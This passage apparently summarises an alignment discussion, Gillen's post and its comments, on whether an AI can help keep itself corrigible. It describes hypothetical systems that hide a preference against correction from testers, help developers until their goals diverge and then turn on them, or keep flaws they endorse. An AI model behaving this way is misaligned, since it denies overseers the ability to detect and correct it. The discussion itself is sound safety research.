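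Gillen considers several ways to keep the process going. Better tools for inspecting a system's internal states would help somewhat, but Gillen expects the benefit to level off once the visible problems are gone. Developers could also keep testing while the system gradually takes on more research, but by then a system that found it would rather not be corrigible might be capable enough to hide this. Reading its written reasoning may not help either, because a flaw may not appear there until the conditions that expose it arise.

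Gillen concludes that this approach is "near guaranteed to fail". Gillen bases this estimate on imagining designs that would pass every available test and go wrong later, and acknowledges that doing so could exaggerate the risk. In the comments, Gillen describes the underlying argument as a generalisation of Carlsmith's counting argument. It therefore has the same weakness, which is that a long list of possible flaws doesn't show how likely training is to produce them.

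Commenters disagreed about how much an AI could help. One had been somewhat optimistic about the basin but now thought there wasn't much of one, because a system might help its developers until it realised that its goals differed from theirs, and then turn against them. Another asked why the system couldn't report problems as they developed. Gillen agreed that this was possible but expected most such changes of mind to be abrupt. A further commenter replied that people who lose their religious faith often do so in stages, with doubts along the way. Gillen accepted the comparison, likening developers to a pastor who tries to notice and redirect the doubts, and agreed that this can sometimes work.

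Another commenter argued that correction need not stop, because more capable systems can do more of it themselves, and people and AI together only need to make progress on average. Gillen replied that the dangerous flaws are not the ones an AI would willingly fix but the ones it would still endorse after thinking about them, as with Byrnes's system that protects its overseer's friend.

Researchers could test part of this disagreement by giving copies of a model many different small defects in corrigibility, letting each copy help with its own retraining, and measuring which defects shrink. This would show in which directions the process pulls the model back toward corrigibility, but only for the defects the researchers had thought of and under the conditions they could create.
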